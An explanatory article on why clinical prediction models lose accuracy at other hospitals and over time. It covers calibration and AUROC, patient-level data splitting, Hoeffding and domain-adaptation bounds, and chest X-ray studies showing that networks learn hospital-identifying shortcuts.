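# External validation failures of clinical prediction models across hospitals and over time

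## How clinical prediction models are built, scored and validated

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now (a diagnostic model) or will have some later event, such as death or readmission (a prognostic model). Clinicians use the estimate to help decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of COVID-19, and notes that clinics routinely use very few of them.

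Before a hospital relies on a model, it needs some evidence that the model will work on new patients. Developers usually get this evidence by training the model on part of their data and measuring its performance on the patients they held out. Many models do well on that test and then do worse at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later. These failures matter for patients, and also for statistics, because the standard guarantees for a trained model assume that future patients come from the same fixed distribution as past ones. Some models do perform well elsewhere, and some fail for reasons unrelated to a change of hospital (too little training data is a common one).

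### From patient data to a probability

*Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) reviews scores including the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which estimates the chance that an adult will die within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. SORT's developers used data on more than 16,000 patients from UK hospitals and chose six variables that staff know before the operation. SORT is a logistic regression. It adds the weighted variables and a constant, called the intercept, to get a total, s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into the probability of death, p, so s is the log-odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training sets the weights and the intercept so that the probabilities fit the outcomes of past patients.

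Other models use far more inputs, and most take them from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital stores diagnoses, test results, drugs and notes. The EHR also shows some of what staff did and when. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that models increasingly use the timing and type of drug and laboratory orders as inputs, and that these ordering habits differ between clinicians and regions.

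*CheXNet* (2017), a well-known example of an image model, is a neural network with 121 layers that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a frontal chest X-ray. Its training collection holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, according to *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020). No one picks the variables by hand; training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the image labels. Software produced those labels by mining the text of radiology reports, as *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) describes.

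Outcomes based on imaging are often a radiologist's opinion, and radiologists can disagree. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52.

### Thresholds, alerts and false alarms

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a predicted probability leads to action. A urologist might suggest a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. In a hospital, the EHR software can recalculate a patient's risk as new results arrive and alert a nurse or doctor once the risk passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who have the outcome but also raises more false alarms.

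Three measures describe a model's performance at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Staff experience PPV directly because it determines how often an alert is worth the interruption.

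PPV depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital where 10% have the outcome | Hospital where 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 60 | 12 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
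| PPV | 60 of 150 = 40% | 12 of 110 = about 11% |

With prevalence π, PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)). The model is the same in both columns and discriminates equally well, but about eight in nine alerts at the second hospital are false. Differences in prevalence of about this size are common. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

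The F1 score, a common summary in imaging papers, has the same dependence because it is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. In the table, F1 falls from 0.48 to 0.18. *CheXNet* reached an F1 of 0.435 on 420 test images, where four radiologists averaged 0.387. The radiologists' own labels served as the reference. The comparison is fair within those images, but neither score would hold in a clinic where pneumonia is rarer.

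### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Clinical papers often call the AUROC the c-statistic, and statisticians call the property it measures discrimination.

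AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed outcome rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the outcome. The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate. A finer check plots observed frequency against predicted risk for groups of patients, and the points for a well-calibrated model lie close to the diagonal.

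Between these two lies a check that fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the observed outcome = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk.

The ideal values are α = 0 and β = 1. A negative intercept α means that predicted risks are too high overall. The calibration slope β measures whether the predictions are too spread out or too close together. For example, if α = 0 and β = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. A slope below 1 is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

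Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model with both faults. Researchers developed it to predict obstructive coronary artery disease, using 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and a later team tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept there was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. Correcting for that intercept alone would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 26%. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%), so a difference in prevalence is not enough to predict whether a model will over- or underestimate risk.

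A model's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays the same. For example, a model might predict risks of 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% for five patients, of whom those at 80% and 40% have the outcome. The average predicted risk is 40%, which matches the observed rate of two in five. There are six ways to pair a patient who has the outcome with one who does not, and the model gives the higher risk to the patient with the outcome in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If every prediction is halved, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC is still 0.83, but the average predicted risk falls to 20%, half the observed rate. An alert threshold of 30%, which used to catch both patients with the outcome, now misses the one whose predicted risk fell from 40% to 20%.

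Two models with nearly equal AUROCs can select very different numbers of patients for treatment if one is poorly calibrated. On about 2 million UK patients, two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the slightly higher AUROC would therefore nearly double the number of men selected for treatment. Reports that give only an AUROC are hard to act on for this reason, especially because calibration usually deteriorates sooner than AUROC over time.

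### Internal validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same hospitals and period as the training data. A common recipe in machine learning, which *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) sets out, assigns about 70% of the data to training, 20% to a "validation" set for tuning the model's settings and 10% to a final test set. (The "validation" set in this recipe is part of model building, a frequent source of confusion, since clinical researchers use the word for the final test.)

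The main purpose of internal validation is to detect overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues took a data set of 20,207 trauma patients and repeatedly fitted a model with 14 predictors, ten of them pure noise, to samples of different sizes. With all the data, the c-statistic was 0.815. In small samples, each model's c-statistic on its own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Internal validation corrects for this kind of optimism, and they prefer to do it by bootstrapping rather than with a single split. Bootstrapping refits the model on many samples drawn with replacement from the full data, measures how much better each refitted model performs on its own sample than on the full data, and subtracts the average difference from the original model's performance. A single split wastes data, and researchers may be tempted to split again until the result looks good.

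Whichever method developers use, they must split the data into training and test sets by patient, not by record, because one patient may supply dozens of blood tests or several X-rays. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* with four imaginary people whose walking speed is the only input. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed barely separates the groups, and a test on people absent from the training data gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. But if each person contributes ten records and the developers split those records at random, the program can reach 100% by matching each test record to the same person's training records, while learning almost nothing about the disease.

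Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on real smartphone data from 30 people performing six activities. Splitting by record gave an error rate of about 2%, while splitting by person gave 7 to 9% when they used all 30 people. In a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), M. A. Little agreed that the problem is important but argued that splitting by person does not fix it. He has a point, at least in that splitting by person makes the error estimate more realistic but does not stop training from rewarding features that happen to identify the particular people in the sample.

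A collection like *CheXNet*'s averages between three and four images per patient. If developers randomly assigned 20% of the images to the test set, a test image from a patient with four images would have a more than 99% chance of having another image from that patient in the training set. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) describes such overlap in a widely used set of eye scans. In one version, 92% of the test data overlapped with the training data, and scores dropped on a later version with no overlap. A 2026 systematic review of dental X-ray models, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, could confirm patient-level splitting in only four of 16 publications.

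Even a clean patient-level split, if it is random, gives each patient the same chance of landing in the test set whatever their age, ward, scanner or year of admission. Every characteristic, including those no one recorded, therefore has the same expected frequency in the training and test sets, and the two differ only by chance. If 20% of patients came through one clinic, a random test set of 2,000 will almost always contain between 18% and 22% from that clinic. Because random assignment produces this resemblance, it is no evidence that next year's patients, or another hospital's, will be similar too. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues therefore call it a misnomer to describe the two sets as independent. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues consider calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average prediction with the event rate, irrelevant at internal validation because the two will match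 almost automatically.

A random split also leaves a hospital's accidental regularities in both the training and test data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a network trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays from several sites. On a random test set, its AUROC was 0.78. When the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, scanner manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the network's apparent skill came from regularities in how the scans were ordered and taken.

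### Temporal and external validation

Temporal validation tests a model on patients from a later period than the training data, and external validation tests it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Some researchers, including Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, count temporal validation as one kind of external validation. The distinction is useful because a later cohort at the same hospital reveals changes in treatment, coding or patient population, while a new hospital differs in equipment, practices and case mix (the mix of patients by age, severity, other illnesses and care setting) all at once.

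External tests also differ in how demanding they are. Testing at a sister hospital with similar patients mainly checks whether the result is reproducible, while testing in another country or at a different level of care checks whether the model is transportable, meaning that it still works in a different setting. When data from many sites are available, developers can include a form of external testing in development by training on all sites but one, testing on the remaining site, and repeating this for each site. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, was tested this way on 74,944 patients in nine UK regions, and its c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

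Researchers disagree about how much external validation to demand of a new model. Some journals refuse to publish one without it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues call that policy outdated because it encourages developers to hold back useful data or run a token test on whatever second data set is available. They argue that a model built on a large, representative data set with sound internal validation may not need an immediate external test. However, developers cannot establish from their own data alone that the data set is representative. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues object to the same policy because a single favourable test elsewhere covers only one place and time, and even good results at dozens of sites do not guarantee good results at the next. Both groups want more validation, spread over more places and repeated over time, and both reject the idea that a model can be permanently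 "validated".

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist of what a prediction model study should report, including any differences between the development and evaluation data. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging a study's quality and risk of bias, including whether the developers kept training data from leaking into the test set.

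## What theory says a guarantee from held-out patients covers

A test on held-out patients gives an error rate, such as 5% of patients misclassified, that would have been slightly different with other test patients. Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies how trained models perform on new cases, can turn that rate into a statistical certificate. A certificate is a guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that the model's error on new patients is below a computed bound. Every certificate depends on an assumption about where the new patients come from.

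### Hoeffding's bound

The simplest certificate uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose a model either flags a patient or does not, and count an error whenever it flags someone without the outcome or misses someone with it. If n patients who played no part in building the model make up the test set, then with confidence at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

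The true error is the probability that the model is wrong about a patient drawn at random from the data-generating distribution, the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes from which all patients are assumed to come. The confidence refers to the random draw of the test set, so if many teams each drew a fresh test set and computed the bound with δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the bounds would hold.

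With 10,000 test patients, a test error of 5% and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 0.012, so the bound is 6.2%. The margin of 1.2 percentage points does not depend on the type of model or the number of inputs, and quadrupling the number of test patients halves it. (A low error rate may still mean little. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a model that never flags anyone also has an error of 5%.)

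Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test patient as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability p, the true error. The danger is a lucky test set, on which the model makes only k errors although p is well above k/n. The proof limits the probability of such luck in four steps:

1. For any λ > 0, making at most k errors is the same event as e^(−λ × number of errors) being at least e^(−λk).
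2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The probability of at most k errors is therefore no more than the average of e^(−λ × number of errors), divided by e^(−λk).
3. Errors on different patients are independent, so the average of the product over patients equals the product of the averages, which is (p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^n.
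4. The best choice of λ, after some simplification, gives a probability of at most e^(−2nt²), where t = p − k/n is the gap between true and observed error. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the bound.

The last step makes the bound looser than necessary. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution lowers the bound in the example from 6.2% to about 5.4%, and Langford recommends this calculation over the formula, especially for low error rates.

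Step 3 assumes that the test results are independent. Suppose the test set has 10,000 X-rays from 2,500 patients, and the model is either right on all four of a patient's images or wrong on all four. The test then gives only 2,500 independent results, and the correct margin is 2.4 points instead of 1.2.

The proof makes less obvious use of the other half of the i.i.d. assumption, that all patients come from one fixed distribution. Hoeffding's inequality still holds if test patients have different probabilities of an error, with p as the average of those probabilities. But the proof doesn't connect that average to future patients. The connection comes from the definition of true error, which assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as the test patients. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory and notes that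 all his results depend on it.

### Training-set bounds and conformal prediction

Hoeffding's bound also holds only if developers choose the model before they see the test results. If they try 100 models on the same test set and keep the best, that model is more likely to have done well by luck. They can allow for this by replacing δ with δ/100, which raises the margin in the example from 1.2 points to just under 2.

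Bounds computed from the training data extend the same idea, since training means choosing among a very large number of models. Uniform convergence bounds limit the gap between training error and true error for every model in a class at once, and they are looser for richer classes. PAC-Bayes bounds use weights that the developer assigns to the possible models before seeing any data, and they loosen the further training shifts those weights. Both kinds of bound account for overfitting, but they assume that training and future patients are independent draws from the same distribution.

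Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, built so that the set contains the right one for, say, 90% of patients. For each patient in a calibration group, the developer computes a score that measures how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's output. With 99 calibration patients, the 90th-smallest score becomes the threshold, and a new patient's set includes every diagnosis that scores no higher. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally probable, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis.

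Even with a poor model, the guarantee requires only that the new patient be exchangeable with the calibration patients, which is a weaker condition than i.i.d. A patient from another hospital may not meet this condition. The 90% coverage is also an average over all patients. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that this average can hide repeated failures on a rare diagnosis.

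### The same model at a hospital with more inpatients

Suppose the 5% error in the example is an average over two groups. Inpatients make up 30% of the hospital's patients and the model is wrong on 12% of them, while outpatients make up 70% and it is wrong on 2%. The overall error is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%. At a second hospital, 80% of patients are inpatients. Even if the model's error in each group is the same there, its overall error is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%, above the certified 6.2%.

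A larger test set at the first hospital would not have revealed the problem. With a million test patients, the bound tightens to about 5.1%, but the error at the second hospital is still 10%. The extra patients only reduce uncertainty about the first hospital's average error. The 10% error does not contradict the theorem, and it is not one of the 5% of cases in which the bound can fail by chance, because the theorem covers only patients from the first hospital's distribution.

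In this example the developers could have bounded the error separately for inpatients and outpatients, because they knew which patients were inpatients. With 3,000 inpatients and 7,000 outpatients in the test set, and δ split equally between the groups, Hoeffding's bound gives at most 14.5% error for inpatients and 3.6% for outpatients. Weighted for a hospital with 80% inpatients, the bound is 12.3%, which is above the true error of 10%. This method works only if the developers recorded the characteristic that differs between the hospitals and the error within each group stays the same. Inpatients at a referral centre may be sicker than inpatients elsewhere, in which case the 14.5% bound no longer applies to them.

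### A bound on error in a new domain

A new hospital can often supply records long before anyone has established its patients' true diagnoses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such unlabelled data can contribute. They call the place that supplied the labelled data the source domain and the new place the target domain. For any model in the class of models under consideration,

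target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two domains. Two models in the class may disagree with each other at different rates at the source and at the target, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, the model in the class with the smallest such sum.

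The proof compares the trained model with the best joint classifier. When the trained model is wrong about a target patient, either the joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. The trained model's target error is therefore at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate of disagreement at the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at the source. At the source, the two can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. So the trained model's target error is at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the joint classifier's source and target errors.

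Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled records because it doesn't depend on outcomes. In outline, they train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence. This is difficult partly because all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for simple classes such as linear classifiers and decision trees, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*.

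The bound is also loose. In the inpatient example, suppose the class contains two models that agree on every outpatient and disagree on every inpatient. They disagree on 30% of patients at the first hospital and 80% at the second, so ½d is at least 50 points and the bound is at least 55%, although the actual error is 10%. Estimating d adds a further margin, which by the theorem's formula is about 48 points for a linear classifier with six inputs and 10,000 unlabelled patients from each hospital. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the error at a particular hospital.

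More data and better algorithms could reduce both problems, but neither would reveal λ, because λ includes an error rate at the target, which can't be computed without the true outcomes of patients there. Consider two new hospitals whose records are distributed exactly as at the source, so that d = 0. The first also diagnoses as the source does, and the model's error there is 5%. The second uses different criteria and records the opposite diagnosis for one patient in five, whether or not the model was right about that patient. The model's error there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%, so the bound implies that λ is at least 18%. Unlabelled records could not be used to tell the two hospitals apart, because they have the same distribution at both.

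Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect the labelling rule to differ little between domains in practice. That may be reasonable for spam filtering, one of their examples. In medicine, clinicians at both hospitals would have to check it, because hospitals can define or code the same disease differently.

### Why unlabelled patients are not enough

The bound above covers methods that train on source data alone. A method that also uses the new hospital's unlabelled records during training might avoid the extra terms. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines that possibility under three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs changes but the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same.

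Earlier work had shown that a small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient, even for a method that ignores the unlabelled records. Covariate shift cannot replace either one. For any method that relies only on covariate shift and a small divergence, or only on covariate shift and a small λ, some assignment of outcomes at the target gives the method an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half, however many source patients and unlabelled target patients it receives.

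A method can be wrong at least half the time at a new hospital even when the divergence is small and covariate shift holds. For example, a blood measurement might run from 0 to 1 in very fine steps, with all patients at the old hospital on odd-numbered steps and all patients at the new one on even-numbered steps. Any interval of the scale contains nearly the same share of patients at both hospitals, so the divergence is tiny. No exact value occurs at both, so covariate shift holds whatever the outcomes at the new hospital are. In one version of the example everyone at the new hospital has the disease, and in another nobody does. The method receives the same data in both versions and makes the same predictions, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more.

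A clinician could fairly object that disease risk does not jump back and forth between neighbouring blood values. A developer can rule this case out by assuming that risk changes smoothly with the inputs, but that is a further assumption, and people often attribute its effect to covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that when there are far more possible inputs than patients, the same input rarely turns up in both samples, so almost any pattern of outcomes is compatible with covariate shift. Electronic health records with hundreds of fields are plainly in that situation. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the required sample sizes grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class of models is known to contain one that is perfect for the target.

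Reweighting, a common remedy, gives more weight in training to source patients who resemble the target patients. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two problems with the same source data and the same unlabelled target data. Reweighting cut the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raised it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

Hospitals often want only an estimate of how an existing model will perform on their patients. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this is no easier in general than building a new model for them. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data, combined with assumptions about the shift, determine an arbitrary model's accuracy at the target only if they also determine the probability of each outcome given the inputs there.

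Unlabelled data from a new hospital can fit two explanations equally well even when they imply different error rates for the same model. Suppose a model flags every patient with a positive blood marker. At the old hospital, 10% of patients are ill, and the marker is positive in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 17% test positive and the model's error is 11%. At the new hospital, 31% test positive. One explanation is prevalence shift, in which the disease is more common but affects the marker in the same way. Then 30% of patients are ill and the error is 13%. Another is covariate shift, in which positive markers are more common but each result implies the same chance of illness as before. Then about 16% are ill and the error is 18%.

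Some practical methods predict accuracy under shift well. Garg and colleagues set a threshold on the model's confidence using source data, then predict accuracy as the share of target cases above the threshold. On image benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though the same proof means that the method must fail for some shifts. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes an error bound that relies on one condition on the class of models. The bound held in practically all of the paper's experiments, but the paper states that no bound can hold for every shift.

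Klivans and colleagues give algorithms that test the unlabelled target data and either reject it or return a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error. The bound still depends on λ, and they prove that no algorithm of this kind can remove that dependence. Their efficient algorithms also require training inputs from idealised distributions, such as the Gaussian, which hospital records do not follow.

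Labels from the new hospital resolve the difficulty. Hoeffding's bound applies to any hospital's own patients, so about 600 randomly chosen patients with known outcomes give a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, and about 3,750 give a margin of 2 points. Covering each class separately takes more patients when the outcome is rare. Han and colleagues give a procedure that does this by recalibrating prediction sets on labelled target data. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labelled patients in each class for the sets to be of any use. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a hospital would have to review about 2,100 patients to find 42.

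### Three readings of a certificate

A hospital that receives a certificate of 6.2% might think it covers the hospital and period that supplied the test patients, similar hospitals, or any future use of the model.

A random split justifies the guarantee only for the same hospital and period. If the developers set some records aside and test the model on a random part of them, the bound holds for the untested remainder without any assumption about how the data arose, because the developers did the random drawing themselves. But those patients' outcomes are already in the files, and a hospital wants to know about patients who have yet to arrive. To extend the bound to them, it must assume that the distribution of its patients and their outcomes stays the same. In the inpatient example, the true error passes 6.2% once the share of inpatients rises from 30% to about 42%, which could happen if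 the hospital moved some of its outpatient clinics elsewhere.

For the certificate to cover similar hospitals, the hospitals would have to be random draws from some population of hospitals, and 10,000 patients from one hospital are a single draw. Hoeffding's bound with n = 1 and δ = 0.05 has a margin of more than 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative. "Similar" is also undefined until someone specifies which characteristics must match. Matching inputs is not enough, because the two hospitals with different diagnostic criteria had identical inputs.

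The certificate does not cover future use, because future patients have no set distribution for it to refer to. Ben-David observes on his research page that the data-generating distribution might change over time, and the impossibility results rule out a guarantee that covers every such change. A developer can still promise, for example, that the error will stay below 6.2% as long as inpatients make up no more than 42% of patients and the error within each group does not rise. Staff can check the first condition from admission records, but checking the second requires the outcomes of recent patients.

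## Experiments that train X-ray classifiers at one hospital and test them at another

The theorems don't show how much worse real models perform at a new hospital, or why. Chest X-rays became a common test case because several hospitals have released large collections with labels for many of the same diseases. Researchers can train a network on one collection and compare its internal AUROC with its AUROC on the others.

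### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested a radiology neural network at a hospital other than the one where it was trained. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays. Of these, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and had also been used in *CheXNet*, 42,396 came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 came from Indiana University's hospital network. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

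They rebuilt *CheXNet* and trained it three times, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
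| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on data from only one hospital had AUROCs 0.055 and 0.085 lower at the other hospital. The network trained on data from both had the highest internal AUROC, 0.931, which fell to 0.815 in Indiana.

Most of that last drop, the one people usually quote, comes from an inflated starting point. Within each hospital, the pooled network had about the same AUROC as the network trained there alone (0.733 against 0.750 at NIH, and 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai). It gains its extra 13 points or so only when the test set mixes patients from the two hospitals, because AUROC then also counts pairs in which the patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital and the patient without it from the other.

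A classifier can often rank a pneumonia image above an image without pneumonia by knowing only which hospital each came from. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher risk than every NIH image therefore ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of all pairs correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

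The pooled network had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, so it had not become worse at reading X-rays. Its internal score predicted its performance there poorly because part of that score reflected its ability to tell two hospitals apart.

Calibration was much worse than ranking. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

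### How a hospital's appearance becomes a shortcut

A network can exploit differences between hospitals only if the images contain information about where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%), and 95.6% of Indiana images.

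One clue to which hospital an image came from was the small metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, since each hospital has its own style of token. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that the other clues were subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

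In the training data, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 for a Mount Sinai image and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 for an NIH image, so they are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. Training does not distinguish a metal token from a cloudy patch in the lung. Weights that respond to the token and raise the predicted risk for all Mount Sinai images greatly reduce the prediction error, so training keeps them. The token is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease.

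The tokens are linked to pneumonia in the same way in held-out images from the same two hospitals, so using them as a shortcut improves the network's score on the internal test. That link is absent in the Indiana images. If the network treats all Indiana images alike, the shortcut does not help rank them by risk. If some of them resemble Mount Sinai's, the network predicts a higher risk for those images for no medical reason.

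Restricting a network to one hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues also used a network to identify which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, and it made no errors on 5,805 images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the X-rays by hand after training the networks.

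### Setting the prevalence by hand

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC (both hospitals) | AUROC in Indiana |
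|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external scores were nearly the same (P = 0.88 for the difference). In every cohort with unequal prevalence, the internal score was significantly higher than the score in Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the effect does not depend on something peculiar to Mount Sinai's patients.

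The gap closed mainly because the internal score fell. The score in Indiana was also highest for the balanced cohort, but its 95% confidence interval (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps that of the lowest-scoring cohort (0.552 to 0.730). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a difference in prevalence between training hospitals inflates internal scores, and weaker evidence that it lowers the network's performance at other hospitals.

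Three of the five comparisons between internal and external scores in the main experiment showed a significant drop: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and the pooled network to Indiana. The two networks trained at a single hospital lost 2.5 and 4.6 points in Indiana, but neither loss was significant. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The NIH network's interval in Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with anything from a ten-point loss to a five-point gain.

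The three sites also labelled their images differently. In Indiana, curators read the reports. At NIH, software with handwritten rules extracted the labels. At Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a text model on 405 reports they had labelled themselves, and it counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The patients differed too. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Some of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai may therefore be due to annotation shift or a change in case mix, and the study could not separate these effects from those of shortcuts. Zech and colleagues pointed out that label differences can also raise a model's score, since a network trained on noisy labels might do better on an external set that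 a physician had labelled carefully.

### COVID-19 images and shortcuts that work at both hospitals

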